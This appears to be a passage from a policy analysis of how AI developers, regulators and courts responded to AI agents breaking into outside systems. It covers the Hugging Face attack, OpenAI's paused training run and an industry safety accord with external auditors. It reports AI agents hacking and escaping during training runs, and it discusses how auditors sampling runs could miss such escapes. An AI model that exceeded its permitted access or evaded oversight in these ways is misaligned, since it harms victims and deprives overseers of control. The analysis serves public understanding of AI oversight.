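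If the FTC contacted companies before its investigation became public, some of the changes in August and September may have followed an official enquiry after all. Outsiders could check this only if the letters were published or described in court.

Forcing METR to testify could also lead developers to share less with outside investigators. A developer lets investigators see how its agents behaved because it expects to learn something from them. If what they see may reach a law enforcement agency, the developer's lawyers will want to limit what they see next time. The FTC might still think forcing testimony is worthwhile, because an outside investigator that the developer invited in is one of the few witnesses who isn't an employee.

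It is also unclear what would satisfy the FTC. According to AI Central, the commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has described the developers' safety campaign as an attempt to lock out competitors. A developer that responded to his investigation by announcing stricter safeguards might only confirm his suspicion.

Axios reported in September on Hawley's Senate inquiry into the Hugging Face breach. The Senate can demand documents and testimony, but it can't fine a company or order a safeguard. In the same week, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, a change in its stated position on legislation. The two events are too close together to show that Hawley caused the change, and OpenAI had already been asking for a single national system.

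OpenAI made the plainest admission at a hearing in Australia, where it called its own response "not good enough". Companies' lawyers usually try to prevent statements like that, so it may have been sincere, or the facts may have left no other answer. But admitting that it had responded badly doesn't commit OpenAI to any particular safeguard.

### An accord that a developer drafted

The main written commitment was a White House pledge, but a developer wrote the first draft. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, began thinking about the pledge at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping. According to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026), Zuckerberg sat next to Mike Johnson, the House Speaker, and they discussed concerns about AI regulation. Zuckerberg then spoke to Jensen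 Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and sent a draft to other executives. Huang helped bring in the other companies, and the companies signed the pledge with Trump about a week after the dinner.

One developer persuaded its competitors, and together they offered the government something it was willing to sign, so this is hardly a case of a regulator persuading developers. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative think tank, saw the event as a shift in the administration's view towards admitting serious safety concerns. If he is right, the officials were the ones who changed their minds. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations thought they hadn't. She told Reuters, in an analysis carried by The Standard, that the government wanted to appear to be listening without giving up its opposition to regulation.

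In the one-page document, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) agreed to four layers of control. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text.

1. Each company will monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The controls must cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
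2. An internal team will check that the controls are working and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will make its own assessment of whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board will oversee all this and receive reports from the internal team and the auditor.

The companies also agreed to meet to develop common standards. They wrote that it might make sense to turn the four steps into law "over time", and that they were committed to the steps whether or not a law required them.

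The clause about hacking is the clearest link between the break-ins and the accord. Mascellino connects the clause to the incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed. A general AI safety pledge written a year earlier would probably not have included it.

The accord has no penalty for breaking it. Trump called it "morally binding" and said he would appoint about ten people to oversee it. Earlier the same day, he had promised never to "stifle" the technology's growth. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text names no common auditor and no testing method.

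Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* (Hindustan Times) lists several others who attended without signing, including executives from the chipmaker AMD and the software company Palantir. Zuckerberg described the text as something "the whole industry could come to". Microsoft and Amazon both develop models and had signed the White House promises of 2023, so the lack of their signatures weakens that claim.

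### Shock, colleagues, rivals or the law

The changes probably had different causes, and the break-ins themselves best explain the pauses. According to Press Trust of India, OpenAI stopped the September run because of what an agent had done during it. The company had its own records of the event, so it did not have to trust anyone else's report. In the decision rule, p (the probability that the danger is real) was close to 1 for this kind of escape, but it was still uncertain how much harm the next one would do.

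Employees had apparently tried to make the same case earlier. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face attack, and that executives had pushed for faster testing. If the report is accurate, it allows a rough before-and-after comparison. Colleagues with relevant expertise failed to persuade the company in private about a new kind of risk. After the attack, the company made far more expensive changes than the ones they had probably asked for. The staff may still have helped by having a diagnosis ready.

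Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had more effect by leaving. He resigned in early September and said that people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Reuters credits his words, among others, with prompting members of Congress to call for regulation. This put public pressure on the whole industry, not just on his former managers.

OpenAI announced its first pause eight days before METR and Redwood published their reports, so publication can't have caused it, though the two groups may have shared findings with the company earlier. OpenAI resumed its largest run two days after the reports came out, which would make sense if the investigation had helped it decide what to repair. The reports more clearly affected officials and the public, who had relied on the two companies' own descriptions of how the agents had behaved and now had specific numbers from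 investigators who didn't sell models.

Agreement among rivals mattered most for proposals that would slow a company down. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei asked for outside evaluators working inside each developer, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Altman agreed with the essay and promised that OpenAI would match that commitment, and Elon Musk posted that Amodei was right.

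Anthropic could go first in admitting outside evaluators because giving them desks and access is a small burden compared with stopping work, and because it had already taken part in a pilot of such assessments. It did not commit to slowing down unilaterally, which is consistent with its decision in February to drop its promise to pause alone, and with the earlier example of two developers waiting for each other.

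The accord did not address the pace of AI development. Two weeks earlier, Zuckerberg had implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security, according to ETV Bharat. A text that he drafted and that six competitors could sign within a week was unlikely to include a slowdown. The companies agreed to terms that none of them would lose much by accepting.

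Fear of the law explains the accord better than it explains the pauses, because a company that expected legislation sooner or later had a reason to write an acceptable version first. The idea for the accord came out of a conversation about regulation, and it was signed five weeks before the midterm elections. A Reuters/Ipsos poll published on 22 September had found that three-quarters of Americans worried that AI companies weren't doing enough to prevent serious harm. That same month, California enacted the first state law on how independent auditors should evaluate AI products.

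The courts posed a more immediate threat to developers than Congress did. Two legal groups filed a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, claiming that it broke California's computer access law and that the agents' autonomy is no defence. Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, warned investors that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Neither the lawsuit nor the warning depended on a new law. Such claims raise F, the penalty in the decision rule for carrying on as before, and they may have given managers a reason to pause that was independent of regulators.

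But threats of this kind work slowly, and OpenAI stopped the September run within days. A company that mainly feared lawsuits might also have disclosed less. Anthropic reported break-ins that no victim is known to have complained about publicly, and each disclosure gave potential claimants information they could use. Its managers either thought disclosure was right or expected the facts to come out anyway and look worse.

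### A start, or what the companies already did

Supporters of the accord can point out that the July attack was a failure of internal controls, and that the signatories promised to monitor for such failures, have outsiders check the monitoring, and tell the board. A safety employee whose warning was ignored could, in principle, also take it to the outside reviewers or the board. The companies also agreed quickly, while Congress had not agreed on a law. According to Duball, Johnson thought technological change had made the House's earlier report on AI obsolete.

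The accord may also have more legal force than it appears to. David Sacks, the Trump adviser who had criticised Anthropic over Fable, argued that securities law would punish companies that failed to fix problems their controls or auditors had found. The argument works roughly like this. A company tells investors that it has strong controls, an auditor tells its board in writing that the controls are failing, and the company neither fixes them nor tells investors. If an agent then breaks into a bank, shareholders can use the voluntary audit as evidence that the directors knew.

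Safety advocates replied in the Reuters analysis that such laws apply only after harm occurs. Lawyers may also try to keep findings from being written down, as they did after cyberattacks. The accord lets each company decide what its auditor may examine and record.

The most common criticism is that the companies promised to do what they were already doing. AP reported that "some" of the steps were measures the companies were already taking in some form or had previously promised. AI Central goes further and says that every signatory already operated all four layers. It also suspects the signatories of seeking an advantage over smaller competitors, which would have to build the whole structure from scratch if the four steps became law, while the signatories would comply from the first day.

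The stronger version is hard to reconcile with what happened next. A White House task force on AI adopted its charter in mid-October, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. On 3 December it met the six companies to set dates. The White House's statement, as reported by CNA (2026), gives these:

| Due | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
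| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting in place controls that stop models from accessing systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to have" an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The six companies needed until the end of December to form an internal team and hire an external auditor, which implies that not all of them already had both. Some may just give existing staff a new name. Anthropic and OpenAI had worked with outside testers for years, whereas xAI had received the lowest possible grade for safety in the Future of Life Institute's index. The accord could therefore repeat what the first two already do but bring real change at xAI, and an average across the six would hide this difference.

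Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's view that the meeting "adds heft" to a nonbinding agreement. The deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has failed, which the September text did not. However, the administration announced no penalty for missing them. It has other ways to put pressure on a company, as it showed with Fable 5, but it hasn't tied them to the accord. The midterm elections may explain the timing, since the companies accepted the deadlines a month afterward, when incoming Democratic committee chairs had promised to investigate them. Alternatively, the task force may have needed seven weeks after adopting its charter to arrange a meeting.

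The auditors are the most promising part of the accord but also the least defined. Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, welcomed them but wanted them to report to an independent federal agency, because an auditor who answers only to Altman or Amodei depends on the company it is judging. The accord's wording is a second weakness. Auditors assess whether controls work "as intended", and the company decides what it intends, so a weak control would pass if it worked as its designers planned.

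How much the auditor can see also matters. If one training or test run in a thousand ended with an agent reaching an outside system, an auditor who examined 500 runs chosen at random would have a 39% chance of finding at least one such case (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰). The auditor would need about 3,000 runs to raise that chance to 95%. The evaluators in Amodei's proposal, who would work inside the company, could see far more than an auditor who visits once a year with a list of questions, but the accord doesn't require companies to use them.

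The order of the deadlines also limits what the first round can find. The companies have to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so the auditors will start without a standard to audit against. The board committees are supposed to meet by the day the standards are due, so at their first review the directors may be able to confirm that a standard exists, but they will have no record of whether anyone has followed it.
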